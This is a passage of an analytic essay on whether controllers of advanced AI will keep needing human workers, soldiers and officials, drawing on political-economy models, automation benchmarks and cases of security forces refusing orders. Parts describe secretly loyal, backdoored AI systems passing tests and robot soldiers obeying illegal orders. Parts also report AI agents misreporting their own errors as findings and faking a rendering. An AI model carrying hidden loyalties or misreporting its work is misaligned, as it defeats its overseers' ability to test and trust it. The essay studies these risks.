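Tools that might make agreements last could also remove rulers' reason to share power, which is that nobody would believe them if they promised anything less. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) sets out a one-period version of the model by Acemoglu and Robinson, who shared that year's Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson. In that version, an elite that can make binding promises never democratizes, because both sides do better if the elite keeps power, promises low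 taxes and avoids a revolt.

Better commitment technology might not help people who want a say, because controllers could use it to guarantee everyone an income while keeping all the power. Many people might accept that deal.

The commitment problem also applies to promises made to rulers in return for giving up power. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that reformers may offer to compensate an elite for stepping aside, but have no reason to pay once it has done so. A controller considering a pact would face the same risk.

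### Votes that rulers can take back

This section has so far treated the vote as permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that coups happen, but argue that excluding people again is difficult once they have formed political parties. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds that unions and other organisations have a stake in democracy and will fight for it, and that the public has more control over the army than before. It points out that all 27 countries that counted as democracies in 1920 were democracies in 2020. However, comparing only those two years misses interruptions in between, such as Hitler's rule in Germany.

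France, one of Acemoglu and Robinson's own historical cases, is a counterexample. The 1848 revolution gave all men the vote, but restrictions in 1850 took it from 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon seized power in 1851. Argentina is another counterexample. According to Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), it had effective male suffrage from 1912, but coups ended democracy in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

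An invented extension of the worked example, which is not part of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, shows how much the value of the vote depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the poor get the vote in the last dangerous year, keep it each later year with probability s, and never regain it if they lose it. The vote adds 0.375 a year to a poor person's income, so it is worth 2.5 + 0.375/(1 − 0.9s).

If s is 1, this comes to 6.25, as before. If s is 0, it comes to 2.875, so a vote that lasts a year is worth no more than a year's transfers. The vote is worth more than a revolt only if s is above about 0.944, so the risk of losing it must be below about 5.6% a year. At that risk, the vote lasts 18 years on average. Argentina's three democratic periods before 1983 lasted 18, 9 and 3 years, an average of 10. A vote that lasts 10 years on average is worth about 4.5, so the poor in the example would revolt.

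The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, and the comparison is biased against the vote because it treats the gains from a revolt as permanent. If the poor were as likely to lose those gains as to lose the vote, they would prefer the vote however fragile it was. But if revolt is a real danger and its gains would last, a fragile vote does not protect the elite either. Rulers then have a selfish reason to make the vote hard to take back, for instance by giving voters control of the army.

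Automation could lower s as well as q. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, a coup costs the elite part of a year's income because it disrupts the economy. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect coups mostly in recessions, when there is less income to lose, and in very unequal countries, where democracy taxes the rich more heavily. An elite that owned an automated economy might lose little income in a coup and avoid a lot of tax. The unions and parties meant to defend democracy would also have less to threaten the elite with. The elite might not need a coup, since it could leave voting rights in place and use lobbying or private armed forces to get the policies it wanted.

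### Peasants and assembly seats in Russia

Dower and colleagues tested the model's oddest prediction, that people get less power when they can threaten revolt more often. In 1864, three years after freeing the serfs, Tsar Alexander II created elected district assemblies called zemstva, which could raise taxes to fund schools and health care. Officials in St Petersburg fixed the number of seats for rural landowners, urban property owners and peasant communities in each district. Across the 365 districts in the study, the peasants' share of seats averaged 41% but ranged from 15% to 69%. The seats mattered, because districts where peasants had more of them spent more on public services.

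The researchers estimated q for each district as the share of years from 1851 to 1863 with at least one peasant disturbance recorded in a Soviet-era chronicle. The average was 30%. In a simple comparison, a district at the 75th percentile of unrest gave peasants only about one percentage point fewer seats than a district at the 25th percentile.

But the chronicle surely missed many disturbances and included some that frightened nobody, and such errors tend to hide a real relationship. Dower and colleagues therefore used two instruments, variables that affect unrest but should not otherwise affect the number of seats. One was the share of serfs in the population in 1858. This depended largely on land the state had granted to nobles decades or centuries earlier, and districts with more serfs had more unrest. The other was religious polarization, which is highest where two faiths are equally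 large. The state relied on religious leaders to keep order, and they were less able to do so in mixed districts. Both analyses adjusted for distance from Moscow, soil, population and whether the district contained a provincial capital.

The same increase in unrest cut the peasants' share of seats from 48.3% to 38.5% with serfdom as the instrument. Using religious polarization as the instrument instead gave an estimate about three quarters as large but much less precise, significant only at the 10% level. The pattern also appears in single districts. In turbulent Solikamsk, in the Urals, officials gave the gentry more seats than there were nobles eligible to fill them. In two quiet districts of Kazan province with similar numbers of nobles, they let peasants dominate the assembly.

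The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. The estimate based on serfdom is ten times the simple one, which is a large difference to attribute to an incomplete chronicle. Serfdom may also have affected seats in other ways, for example if officials thought former serfs were unfit to govern. Dower and colleagues checked for this by adjusting for the number of rural schools in 1860, and the result barely changed.

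They then tested the model's explanation for the pattern. If Russia's rulers gave restless peasants fewer seats because they could buy them off instead, those peasants should later have benefited from redistribution. This should be clearest in districts with no assembly, where peasants had only their capacity for unrest to bargain with. The researchers measured redistribution by new rural schools between 1860 and 1880 and compared 488 districts, 123 of which had no assembly.

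They found the opposite. Peasants in places with more unrest seem to have got fewer schools as well as fewer seats. In districts without an assembly, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of years with unrest went with about 0.09 fewer new schools per 1,000 rural residents, compared with an average of 0.27. In districts with an assembly, the drop was only about 0.02 and was not statistically significant. The result held after accounting for non-school spending.

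Dower and colleagues suggest that officials may have feared that seats would give rebellious peasants access to the machinery of the state. The officials had recently seen a concession backfire, when freeing the serfs led to more unrest. The central government also paid for the troops who put down revolts, and may have given nobles more control in restless districts so that they would keep order themselves. The researchers think it is less likely that officials were simply punishing the peasants, partly because the allocation of seats didn't change until 1890, when peasants lost some.

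The Russian evidence therefore supports the model's prediction about frequent threats but not its explanation. This is a problem for applying the model to AI, because the claim that rulers will grant rights when people have a last chance to threaten them depends on that explanation. If Russia's rulers kept seats from the peasants they feared most, they were trying to keep their opponents weak rather than choosing between believable and unbelievable promises, and controllers of AI could do the same.

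### Coordination, repression and the need for labour

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the poor can act together. In their account, rebels can exclude anyone who stays at home from the gains, so nobody has a reason to let others take the risks. They acknowledge that people might still hold back because they expect everyone else to, but they set this problem aside. In practice, these expectations can decide the outcome. If most people think a government is secure, few will join a revolt, which keeps the government secure.

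The elite in their model also has no army, so it can offer transfers or the vote but cannot send in troops. Aidt and Jensen's version adds repression as an option. In the worked example, democracy costs each member of the elite 15, the difference between 40 and 25. An elite that could reliably put down a revolt for less than 15 per member would do so and share nothing. Automated enforcement could make repression this cheap before people had used their last chance to bargain.

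Sharing power may also look more dangerous to rulers than it does in the model, where the poor stop being a threat once they can vote. Paine (2024) argues in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* that sharing power also strengthens the opposition, so a ruler may refuse to do it even if refusing sets off a revolt. Russia's officials seem to have had a similar worry.

Partial reforms don't fit the original model either. In the model, extending the vote to a minority of the poor is worthless because they still couldn't set taxes. But Britain extended the vote in stages over many decades. The model also treats each year as either dangerous or quiet, so it can't describe leverage that shrinks a little every year. Theorists use models of shifting power for that.

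The model's most important omission for the question of AI is rulers' need for people's labour, which is the subject of much of the argument about automation. The elite in the model fears a revolt, but everyone earns an income from their own capital, so the elite would lose nothing if the poor stopped working. A general strike could replace the revolt, but strikers do not usually end up owning the economy, so a strike would probably be worth less than 5 to them. If it was worth less than 2.875, the elite could end it with a single payment, even if the workers knew they could never strike again.

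## How long will controllers of AI need human workers?

Controllers of AI will probably stop needing human researchers and office workers years before they stop needing people to wire data centres, repair the grid and install machines in chip factories. In late 2026, AI agents (programs that do computer tasks with little supervision) can finish many jobs of a few hours on their own, but few whole projects. Robots do very little of the physical work that keeps the computers running. As fewer people are needed, those who still are may gain leverage while everyone else loses it, including people who still have jobs.

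### AI research and software

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how many of the tasks researchers gave to the company's agents were finished without human help, grouped by how long each task would take a person. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

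Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may have come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate, rather than from better models.

At a 46% success rate, agents still need a lot of human help on longer projects. If a project consisted of five such tasks, each with an independent chance of success, agents would finish all five unaided about 2% of the time. In practice, researchers notice failures and step in. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

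OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, which implies that losing the agents would hurt about as much as losing that many colleagues. This is close to a direct measure of dependence. But a team would presumably part with its least essential members first, so the answer is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone left.

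People still seem to supply most of the judgment. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews in which OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and said humans had come up with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

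Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development work is led by its model Claude. It estimates that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment to confirm this.

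If every AI researcher resigned tomorrow, the existing models would keep running. Controllers would mainly lose future progress, which matters most to a company or government whose rivals still have their researchers. Researchers therefore have leverage while that competition continues, but AI agents are reducing it faster than in any other kind of work considered here.

### Office work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Its graders checked each result by hand against the standard they would apply to an employee, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met this standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2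 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general benchmarks.

Two Claude models matched a contractor's work in analysing a data centre. But on research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a problem for employers who hope to use AI to check AI-generated work.

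Somebody may still have to redo AI work that earns a high score. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Anyone relying on the report would have needed a person who understood the experiment to catch the error.

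But the test also understates progress, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, AI can take over much of an office's work while still failing everything on the test.

Freelance projects are another way to measure office work, since a paying client either accepts the result or does not. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare AI's work with a professional's on projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent's success rate has risen from 2.5% of projects to 15.8%, reached by Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance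 jobs*, this increase took eight months. Each project gets up to 24 hours of computing time, and a second agent criticises the work so the first can revise it. Judges still have to look closely, since they could catch one rendering faked by GPT-5.5 only by opening the 3D model.

Long projects with scattered information are harder for AI. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test built from multi-week projects, with thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The best performer, Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, at about 40 minutes per task.

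In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He points out that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. A hospital administrator, for example, may also have to calm an angry surgeon or walk to a ward to see why a bed is still empty.

The cost of AI may protect some office work for a while. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that many tasks already don't justify paying for Fable 5.2. But workers who are kept on because they are cheaper than AI have little leverage, since their employer could switch to AI if they went on strike.

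### Chips, construction and power

AI models run on chips in data centres, and people still make the chips, build the data centres and connect them to the grid. The staffing company Kelly Services advises data centre employers to recruit from telecommunications and utilities, according to *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds* (Kalser, 2026). For now, the AI boom has made these workers harder to replace, because the companies expanding AI fastest compete with phone and grid operators for some of the same technicians.

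Chip factories need people to install, adjust and repair their machines, even though overhead carriers move the silicon wafers between them. In 2023 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, postponed production at its new Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. It brought in technicians from Taiwan to help. AI may help more with chip design, one of the fields that Kan and colleagues expect frontier models to affect most, but the chips must still be made in a factory.

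If chip factory workers walked out, AI systems would keep running, because the chips already in data centres would work for years. Controllers would at first be unable to add more chips, and later unable to replace those that failed. A strike by power workers could disrupt AI systems sooner. Much of a power station runs automatically, but control-room staff respond to unusual faults and line crews repair the grid after storms. A data centre with its own gas turbines could keep running longer, as long as fuel and spare parts kept arriving.

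### Transport and physical maintenance

Self-driving cars already carry passengers in several cities, with staff helping remotely. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many cars operated by Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped in the road. Waymo had programmed them to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that staff were slow to reply, and Waymo suspended the service.

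Freight gives workers more leverage because shops and factories keep limited stocks. The American company Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. More than two million people drive heavy trucks in the United States. Even 10,000 driverless trucks, each doing the work of two people, would replace about 1% of these drivers.

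Physical maintenance may be the hardest work to automate, because every building and every breakdown is a little different. Data centres are easier to start with because they have flat floors and standard racks. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* that Meta is testing robots for jobs ranging from swapping cables to restarting servers. Controllers could therefore stop needing people to maintain their computers well before robots can replace plumbers in homes.

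The number of robots also limits how fast machines can replace human workers. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. That is roughly one for every 750 workers in the world. Most do repetitive factory jobs and could not fix a transformer. Even if the number of robots doubled every year and the new ones could do any physical job, it would take nine or ten years to have one for every worker.

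Controllers might need far fewer. If 2% of today's jobs were enough to keep their own chips, power and supplies going, four doublings would provide a robot for each of those jobs. A ruler who wants a prosperous country full of human workers depends on far more people than one who, much like the wealthy family with robots in Carvalho's example, would settle for a self-sufficient AI industry.

### Forecasts of full automation

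Forecasts of full automation differ by most of a century, partly because small changes in the question produce very different answers. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. It gave a 10% chance that every *occupation* could be automated by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, though the two questions describe nearly the same achievement. Both concern when automation becomes possible, and employers might take much longer to adopt it.

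The survey is also old for a field that moves this fast, and its two forecast dates were already 13 and 48 years earlier than those in a similar 2022 survey. At the other extreme, Amodei wrote in January 2026 that if AI keeps improving at its recent pace, it will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. Hong and colleagues mention a narrower forecast by their colleague Anson Ho. In an earlier test, AI failed all the tasks from his own job, and he predicted that it would no longer fail them all by the end of the decade.

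Separate estimates for the kinds of work that controllers need most are more useful here than a single date for full automation. The ranges below are rough judgments that assume AI keeps improving quickly.

| Kind of work | What would stop if people walked out now | Time until little would stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and software | Much of the progress on new models | 2–5 years |
| Office work | Orders, payments and planning, over days or weeks | 3–10 years |
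| Transport | Deliveries of food, fuel and parts, within days | 5–15 years |
| Data centre maintenance | Some computing capacity, over weeks or months | 5–10 years |
| Chipmaking | Growth in computing power, over months | 10–20 years |
| Construction and power supply | New sites at once, and the grid after serious faults | 10–20 years |

The longer estimates are the least certain, because they depend on the shorter ones. If AI takes over most research within five years, it could speed up robotics and shorten the time before robots replace electricians. Builders would still have to construct the robot factories, and people would have to trust the robots around live cables and heavy loads, so the automation of physical work will probably lag behind that of research by at least several years.

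### When one essential task still needs people

People may keep more than 10% of their leverage after 90% of the economy is automated. If the remaining tasks are essential, the people who do them can stall everything else by refusing to work. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used similar reasoning to argue that AI might not produce explosive growth. When tasks can't substitute for one another, the task that is hardest to improve limits output, however cheap the others become.

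In the simplest version, each unit of output needs ten different tasks, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Output is then Y = min(x₁, x₂, …, x₁₀), where each x is the number of times that task is completed in a day. If there are 100 workers, ten trained for each task, and each completes one task a day, output is 10. If machines then take over nine of the tasks, at almost no cost and in any quantity, output is still 10, because only ten people can do the last one.

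Now suppose the other 90 workers retrain for that task. Output rises to 100, which is also the most the electricity supply allows. The workers' share is again (T − d)/2, half of what their cooperation adds.

| Stage | Output (T) | Output without workers (d) | Workers' share | Each worker able to do the remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Nine tasks automated, ten specialists left | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
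| Nine tasks automated, everyone retrains | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Machines can also do the last task 90 times a day | 100 | 90 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Full automation | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Automation makes each remaining worker ten times better off until machines can do most of the last task. The workers then fall back to 0.05 each, although the economy is ten times as rich as when they started. Because their leverage does not shrink steadily as automation advances, rising pay in the remaining jobs would be poor evidence that people can safely wait to bargain.

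In this example, if only ten specialists can do the last task, the other 90 workers get nothing unless the specialists bargain on their behalf. Controllers would have good reason to pay the specialists well and deny everyone else a vote, much as Britain's reformers did not extend the vote to farm labourers in 1832.

Real bottlenecks are usually easier to get around than this one. A company can redesign a product to avoid a difficult step, stockpile parts or buy from another country. It also has more reason to automate a task as the people doing it become more expensive. In the third row, the controllers keep 50 units a day, so they would pay up to another 50 for a machine that did all of the last task. The bottleneck argument is therefore good evidence that workers' leverage can survive partial automation, but weak evidence that it will last.

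The economist Pascual Restrepo argued in 2025 that computers able to do all valuable work would eventually take over every bottleneck, meaning the work the economy needs to keep growing. People might still earn wages from other work, which he calls supplementary, but labour's share of total income would fall towards zero.

### Jobs without leverage

Even if most people keep their jobs, they may lose the ability to stop anything important. The economist Alex Imas expects employment to move to a "relational sector" of work that customers value because a person does it, such as nursing, therapy, teaching, childcare and live performance. In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, the blogger Fernando Borretti starts from this forecast and accepts for the sake of argument that there might be no mass unemployment. But he says that nothing would happen if all the world's podcasters went on strike.

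Borretti summarises his view in a formula:

Power ⇔ (Violence or Work) and Coordination

A group has a say in how its country is run if and only if its members can act together and can either fight or withhold essential work. Medieval peasants grew the food, but they were scattered and illiterate, so they could not use that leverage. Soviet citizens were educated and did all the work, but surveillance and censorship kept them from organising. In an economy run by AI, people might communicate easily but have no essential work to withhold. Borretti adds that AI could watch them closely enough to prevent coordination, and that autonomous weapons would remove the option of fighting.

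Workers in some of Imas's jobs have more leverage today than podcasters do. If teachers or childcare workers strike, parents have to stay at home, and their employers lose output. But this leverage depends on employers needing the parents' work. Once they no longer do, a school closure would upset millions of families but do controllers little harm. Nurses might keep some influence over rulers who insisted on human care for themselves, but a small, well-paid staff could provide that care.

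The formula works better as an account of what makes a group hard to ignore than as a rule about who has power. South African miners did essential work and coordinated their 1946 strike, but it still failed. Pensioners can vote even though they have neither essential work nor coordination. Borretti thinks that if his prediction fails, the most likely reason is institutional inertia, since everyone with influence might prefer to keep the existing system going.

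One objection is that rich countries moved most of their workers into services without becoming dictatorships. Borretti replies that a country still depends on physical work even if few people do it. Services make up about 80% of the French economy, but strikes in the other sectors can still paralyse the country. In his view, office workers are "free-riding" on the ability of truck drivers and dockers to shut things down. If he is right, office workers have a stake in whether truck drivers bargain for everyone or only for themselves.

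Borretti dislikes this reply because it is hard to falsify. It implies that democracies could look healthy until AI has replaced the last essential workers and then collapse, so decades of stable democracy would not be evidence for or against his argument. Researchers could test one prediction of his argument sooner. When automation removes a group of workers from essential work, such as dockers at an automated port, they should find it harder to win concessions than similar workers elsewhere, even if they move to other jobs at the same pay. That result would support the link between essential work and leverage, but it would not show that voters lose their rights once nobody's work is essential.

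## How long will controllers need human soldiers, police and officials?

Controllers of AI will probably need some human enforcers for another decade or more, because machines cannot yet arrest people, search homes or guard prisons on any scale. But they may need far fewer much sooner. A port that automates most of its work must still keep the people who can do the last essential job, whereas a ruler who needs only a tenth of his soldiers can choose those most likely to obey. Enforcers could therefore lose their leverage well before machines replace them all.

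### How refusal spreads

A ruler's order to fire on a crowd must pass through generals and unit commanders to soldiers with rifles. Any of them can refuse it, delay it or pretend not to have understood. A soldier who refuses alone risks prison or execution, so each person's decision depends on what they expect the others to do.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled riots in which each person joins once enough others have. The economist Timur Kuran later used similar reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. The model also applies to soldiers. Suppose a ruler orders ten commanders to clear a square. The first will refuse whatever happens, the second will refuse if one other has, the third if two others have, and so on, so all ten refuse. If the second commander is slightly more cautious and waits for two refusals, only the first refuses and the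 other nine obey.

Nobody could have told these two armies apart in advance, because commanders have good reason to hide their doubts. A ruler can't be sure his army will obey an order until he gives it, so he has to be careful about giving it, and enforcers can limit what he does even if they never refuse anything.

### Leipzig, Dhaka and Antananarivo

On 9 October 1989, at least 70,000 people marched around central Leipzig, in East Germany, to demand reform. The government had assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and members of the workers' militia, though some of the militia failed to turn up. Three local party secretaries had joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in the district, telephoned Egon Krenz in Berlin for instructions, but Krenz did not call back until the march was almost over. By then the forces in Leipzig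 had orders to act only in self-defence. They never mutinied, but officials at several levels avoided being the one who ordered a massacre. The party removed its leader, Erich Honecker, on 18 October, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

In Bangladesh, soldiers refused to shoot protesters only after many people had been killed. In July 2024, student protests against a quota for government jobs grew into a movement to remove the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, found that on 20 and 21 July the army protected police who were shooting at protesters on the Dhaka–Chittagong highway. Some soldiers also fired on protesters. According to witnesses, junior officers increasingly resisted orders to shoot, and at a large meeting on 3 August they told the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, that they did not want to fire on protesters.

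At least 91 people died in clashes the next day, and the government imposed a curfew. That evening Zaman and his generals decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce it, Reuters reported (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024, *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate*). According to the EU's asylum agency, EUAA, Zaman told Hasina's office on 5 August that the army could not keep protesters away from her residence. She left by helicopter at about 2 p.m., just before protesters stormed the residence.

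The Reuters account relies partly on anonymous officers, but the UN's witnesses support its main point that Zaman's own ranks pressured him. The refusal was still late and partial. UNOG Newsroom reported a UN estimate that as many as 1,400 people may have died in July and August, and security forces shot most of them.

Madagascar's army changed sides faster. Protests over water and power cuts began there on 25 September 2025. The UN had counted at least 22 deaths by the time soldiers joined in, according to News On AIR's *Groups of soldiers join anti-govt protesters against President Rajoelina's rule* (2025). On 11 October an army unit called CAPSAT urged the security forces to refuse orders to shoot, and its soldiers joined the crowd in the capital, Antananarivo. President Andry Rajoelina left the country the next day on a French military aircraft. The armed forces minister endorsed the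 mutineers' choice of a new chief of staff.

CAPSAT runs the army's personnel, logistics and technical services, as DW's *Why is the CAPSAT army unit so influential?* (2025) explains. It is not a front-line combat unit. It backed the revolt that brought Rajoelina to power in 2009, and he later placed loyalists in other units to prevent a repeat. The loyalists did not save him, perhaps because they expected CAPSAT to win.

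Refusal brought down both governments, but bringing down a government is different from making rulers share power. Bangladesh got a civilian interim government. In Madagascar, the army made CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, president, and he promised elections within two years. After one year, his government had not delivered the political "refoundation" it had promised, according to allAfrica's *A Year After Madagascar's Gen Z Protests and Rajoelina's Ouster* (2026). Enforcers who can remove a ruler can bargain for themselves first, which may leave protesters with very little.

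### When soldiers obey

In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it into Beijing to impose martial law. Crowds blocked the first columns of troops, which withdrew to the outskirts. But few other commanders followed Xu's example. The government replaced him and brought in units from several regions. On the night of 3 June they began shooting their way into the centre of the city and killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Xu's own army took part. A military court sent Xu to prison for five years.

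Rulers can also choose enforcers who are unlikely to sympathise with protesters. Most Bahraini citizens are Shia, but the Sunni monarchy had filled its police and army with Sunnis, including many from countries such as Pakistan and Jordan. When mass protests began in February 2011, these forces stayed loyal. The next month Saudi troops arrived to support the government, and Bahrain's own forces cleared the protesters' camp. An obedient machine would be even less likely than a foreign recruit to side with protesters.

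### How often defection decides the outcome

The political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, and violent ones 26%. In a 2008 article, they reported that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. The 46 must refer to odds, because 46 times even a 5% chance would be more than 100%. By that ratio, a campaign with a 10% chance of success without defections would have about an 84% chance with them.

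Their later book found that the largest nonviolent campaigns had about a 60% chance of causing defections, much higher than the chance for the smallest campaigns. A bigger crowd is more likely to include soldiers' relatives and makes the government look weaker.

The figure of 46 probably exaggerates the effect of defection, since soldiers are also more likely to abandon a government that already looks beaten. Protest can also fail against governments that depend on human soldiers. Machines had replaced almost no soldiers by 2020, when Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, down from a peak of about 65% in the 1990s. Chenoweth suggested that campaigns had become smaller and relied too much on street demonstrations, and that governments had learned how to divide them.

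### An AI workforce loyal to a few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed account of how AI could let rulers do without human enforcers. It considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No such systems existed when the report came out. The report identifies three ways they could make a coup easier, even in an established democracy.

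1. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Forethought does not expect companies to build such systems by default, but it thinks pressure from leaders or a war could push developers into it. In one of its scenarios, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so they obey some illegal orders.
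2. Someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties, which behave normally until that person calls on them. A chief executive who had replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would design the one after it, and the hidden loyalty could eventually reach military systems that had passed every test.
3. A few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. They might use them to hack an army's robots, or to build weapons without needing employees who could warn the public.

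These dangers would arrive at different times. Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a leading model unnoticed, because the work would take many skilled people. AI researchers can therefore act as enforcers, since a chief executive who wants a secretly loyal model needs them to help or not to notice. This check could disappear within a few years if AI takes over most AI research. A secret robot army is further off, because people still have to build and equip the factories.

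Amodei similarly fears that a drone army could have too few "fingers on the button", allowing one person or a handful to run it without anyone else's cooperation. He points out that democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence agencies on their own citizens, but that AI tools need so few operators that they might get around these safeguards. Someone is more likely to tell a journalist about an illegal surveillance programme if it takes thousands of analysts than if it takes five.

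Forethought argues that a ruler who seized power with human help could later replace even his closest allies with AI. Anyone thinking of joining such a coup would therefore have a selfish reason to refuse, if they realised this in time.

### Surveillance and unrest in China

Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd only if a crowd forms. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, tried to stop opposition long before it reached that point. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 East Germans, and an even larger number of informants. Even so, it could not read every letter or listen to every call. Amodei expects that powerful AI could read and understand all the world's electronic communications, and list everyone who disagrees with a government.

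The best evidence on what AI surveillance has done so far comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the facial recognition study that Carvalho cites, combined nearly three million government contracts with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. It tested whether local police and other security agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. It followed each prefecture, a unit of local government, over time and adjusted for nationwide shocks.

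Places with more unrest did buy more of the systems. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varied), purchases later rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Places with growing unrest might have been about to buy the systems anyway, so the researchers also looked at unrest that depended on local weather. A storm, for example, can keep people at home on a day when others are protesting elsewhere. This weather-related unrest had a larger effect, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

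Beraja and colleagues tested whether the purchases worked by comparing how places reacted to weather that usually made unrest more likely. Such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest where agencies had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition, and about half the effect where they had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI systems bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the results merely reflect richer or better-run local governments.

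The evidence that purchases followed unrest is stronger than the evidence that they reduced it. In some versions of the analysis, the reduction is significant only at the 10% level, and agencies chose where to install the systems. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Even a moderate reduction could matter a lot, though, if it keeps crowds below the size at which soldiers begin to hesitate.

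Police hiring is more direct evidence of how many enforcers a ruler needs. A year after a police department bought facial recognition, it hired fewer officers, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The police still needed people, but fewer of them had to face the public. Analysts who see a name and a photograph on a screen may find it easier to follow an order than officers who meet the person.

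### Weapons, robots and paperwork in late 2026

AI already helps choose whom to attack. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts checked each target. If the officers' account is right, a human still had to approve each strike but had little time to find a reason to refuse.

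Most armed drones still need human crews. In Ukraine, a small team typically launches and steers each attack drone, although software can take over for the last few hundred metres once the pilot has picked a target. In 2025 the researcher Kateryna Bondar reported that this software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. One pilot can therefore hit as many targets as several could without it, though a human still picks each target. In January 2026 Amodei described drone warfare in Ukraine as not yet fully autonomous.

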